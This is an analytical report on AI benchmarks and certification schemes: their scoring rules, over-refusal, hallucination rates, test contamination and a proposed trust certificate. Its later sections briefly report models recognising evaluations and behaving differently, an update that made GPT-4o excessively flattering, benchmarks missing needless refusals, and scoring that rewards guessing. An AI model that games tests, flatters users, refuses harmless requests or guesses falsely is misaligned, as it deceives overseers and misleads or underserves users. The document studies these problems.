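Of the 12 models in the original study, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 0.82. All 12 scored at least 0.99 on privacy and data governance, partly because the test for memorised personal data could not detect any. Guldimann and colleagues call existing privacy tests simplistic. These near-perfect privacy scores raise the overall averages. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.72 overall despite scoring only 0.40 for robustness and safety. Without the privacy score, its average would be 0.66.

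In a later study, INSAIT found that small models derived from DeepSeek's models limited toxic content well but did poorly on cybersecurity and bias. COMPL-AI is free, so developers pay only for computing when they test their own models. Its project page lists 23 benchmarks, with more planned, and a public leaderboard. The framework has no pass mark, and its makers warn that the scores have no legal force.

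### AIUC-1: a certificate linked to insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as handling refunds with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements fall under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

An outside auditor checks the provider's policies and safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, produce harmful answers or misuse the tools it controls. The provider must meet every mandatory requirement. A certificate lasts a year, and testers return at least every three months, which suits products that change often. Surveillance for a management-system certificate is yearly.

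The applicant pays the auditor, as is usual in certification, which gives the auditor a reason to please the applicant. Insurance may counteract this, because an insurer that covers a badly tested agent must pay for the agent's mistakes. But a buyer learns only that an agent passed, not by how much or how its provider balanced one requirement against another.

### One pair of models, several winners

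The choice of decision rule can reverse a ranking even when everyone accepts the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025) gives results for seven models on six dimensions.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Safety | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Privacy | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Ethics | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.62 | 0.61 |
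| Total | 0.62 | 0.60 |

DeepSeek R1 has a higher total score than Llama 4 Maverick and scores higher on five of the six dimensions. But Llama ranks first if models are judged by their worst dimension, because its lowest score is 0.45 and DeepSeek's is 0.39. Only Llama would pass if the minimum were 0.40 on every dimension. A law firm that cared most about truthfulness and privacy might instead require 0.55 on each of those two, which only DeepSeek would pass.

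Changing the weights has less effect here. Llama overtakes DeepSeek only if fairness counts for more than 41% of the total, assuming the other five dimensions share the rest equally. A buyer who considers fairness essential would therefore do better to set a minimum fairness score than to adjust the weights.

Separate thresholds can also exclude the models with the highest average scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) covers four areas of risk. GPT-5 had the highest average (0.93), followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.90). Both would have failed a minimum of 0.85 in each area, GPT-5 because of its score for content safety (0.83) and Claude because of its score for system and operational risks (0.81).

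Some publishers award certificates based on an average score. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), marked as preliminary, gives an A for an overall score of at least 80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an A with 81, the average of its sub-scores of 74, 100 and 68. If every sub-score had to reach 80, none of the 17 models would get an A.

### Needless refusals

A chatbot that refused all 12,000 AILuminate prompts would give no harmful answers and so qualify for an Excellent grade. The test contains no harmless questions, and MLCommons does not measure whether a system refuses too much. It does forbid developers to study the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse those topics. On medical and legal questions, the judges accept either a refusal or a disclaimer and do not check whether the advice is correct.

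A chatbot that refused everything would fail COMPL-AI's tests of general knowledge and coding. But COMPL-AI would probably not detect ordinary over-refusal, since none of the benchmarks Guldimann and colleagues describe uses harmless questions that sound dangerous. AIUC-1 does not appear to limit needless refusals, and insurance provides little incentive to add a limit, because customers wrongly turned away by an agent seldom make claims.

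One of the five tests in Stanford's HELM Safety, XSTest, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on XSTest but only 0.65 on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests. Its average was still 0.91. Averaging can also hide excessive refusals. A model with zero on XSTest and perfect scores on the other four tests would average 0.80, not far below Grok 4's 0.84. China's separate limits on harmful answers and refusals are better suited to this conflict than an average.

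### Guessing and admitting ignorance

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often language models give wrong answers to factual questions when they could have declined to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm did not run all the models at the same effort setting, but that is unlikely to explain the 55-point gap between the highest and lowest of these rates. Stanford HAI reports earlier results for 26 models, which ranged from 22% to 94%.

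An accuracy figure doesn't show these differences because it counts a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same way. Two models could each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly even if one had the highest autumn rate and the other the lowest.

| Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Correct share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 600 | 236 | 164 | 60% | 72% |
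| 4% | 600 | 16 | 384 | 60% | 97% |

Both have an accuracy of 60%, yet a user of the first would receive almost 15 times as many false answers.

Ranking models by accuracy also encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of success is worth making. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A guess that is right with probability p then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

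p > c/(1 + c).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is three points, only when it is more than 75% sure. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose is much worse than a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

Declining to answer also has a drawback, because it can lower accuracy. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions includes 200 on which a model has a 30% chance of being right. If the model guesses, it gets about 60 of them right and 140 wrong. If it declines them all, it avoids the 140 errors, but its accuracy on the whole test falls by about six percentage points. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a certificate should give both the share of questions answered correctly and the share answered wrongly.

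### When the tested system is not the one people use

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

A model's grade can also depend on the safeguards around it. In AILuminate's English results, Mistral Large was rated Fair by itself but Good with a filter on its output. COMPL-AI tests the model in isolation, so its scores may not describe a product with such filters. AILuminate can test the whole system, and its rules forbid companies from using a result to advertise a system whose weights, instructions or safety features differ from those tested. MLCommons relies on technical checks and developers' declarations to enforce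 this, and can ban offenders permanently.

Updates can also make a test report out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model excessively flattering. The product's name had not changed, so a buyer with an earlier test report could not have told from the name that the report no longer applied.

Developers may also train on the test questions, sometimes by accident when they collect text from the internet. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. It will score 64%, a large enough gain to change its place in many rankings. COMPL-AI's benchmarks are exposed to this problem because they are public. AILuminate's secret prompts are safer, but not completely safe, because MLCommons has to send them to the developer's computers when it tests a model that runs there.

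Language models may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to program its cars to do so. Research in 2025 and 2026 showed that advanced models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated and behave differently. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) concludes that benchmarks can underestimate risk most for the systems that most need scrutiny. Keeping test questions secret does not solve this, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. Monitoring models in ordinary use would help, as it does for cars.

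### The case for ranking deployed systems

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, argues for independent certification of AI systems in use. It starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't distinguish good products from bad ones won't pay extra for quality, so sellers have little reason to provide it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital investors in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

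One paper compares ten existing instruments, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and HELM Safety, and finds that none requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. It proposes that a body independent of the AI industry examine the whole system, including its interface, its users and the organisation around it. All certified systems would have to meet basic standards of governance and risk. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit, such as better access to a service. The results should let buyers "rank systems against one another on their trustworthiness".

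Basic standards for all would stop a provider from using benefits to excuse a serious safety failure. The ranking is harder to defend. Papakonstantinou and colleagues take the LEED certificate for green buildings as a model, and its points system lets good energy performance offset poor performance on water. They do not explain how a certifier should order two systems when one is safer and the other more useful. The comparison of DeepSeek and Llama shows that the order could depend as much on the certifier's formula as on the systems.

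Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that the necessary measurements do not exist yet. They reply that leading developers already produce safety evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and verify. The lowest tier could use this evidence now, and the thresholds could rise as methods improve.

The reply works for the lowest tier, but the paper's own criticisms weaken it for the rest. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that current evaluations examine models instead of deployed systems, that capable models can game them, and that no mature measures of benefit exist. Standardising such evidence would make it easier to compare but no more valid. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) also points out that established benchmarks "were not designed to measure the systemic risks" that the new EU rules address, and *A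 Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) finds that standardised assessment procedures are missing. Certification could reasonably begin with a few well-measured uses, but a general ranking of trustworthiness seems premature.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply to the objection that law is the proper instrument by arguing that law and certification are complementary. Law sets a minimum but moves slowly, and certification can inform buyers in the meantime. They cite a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

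The argument about speed is convincing, especially since the EU has postponed its own rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. But it does not settle who has the authority to decide how much safety to give up for usefulness. In Connecticut, the state defines the objectives and private organisations only check whether systems meet them. That example supports certification, but also the objectors' view that elected governments should set the objectives. A private certifier that acts before any law exists has to choose the thresholds itself.

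The proposal also leaves open who would pay. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a certifier with no conflict of interest with the AI industry, which is difficult if AI companies pay its fees. They concede that buyers may ignore the certificate unless procurement rules, insurers or regulators take it into account. Large buyers made SOC 2, a voluntary audit of data security, nearly compulsory by demanding it from their suppliers. If they demanded the AI certificate too, they could also help pay for it and insist on seeing the separate scores.
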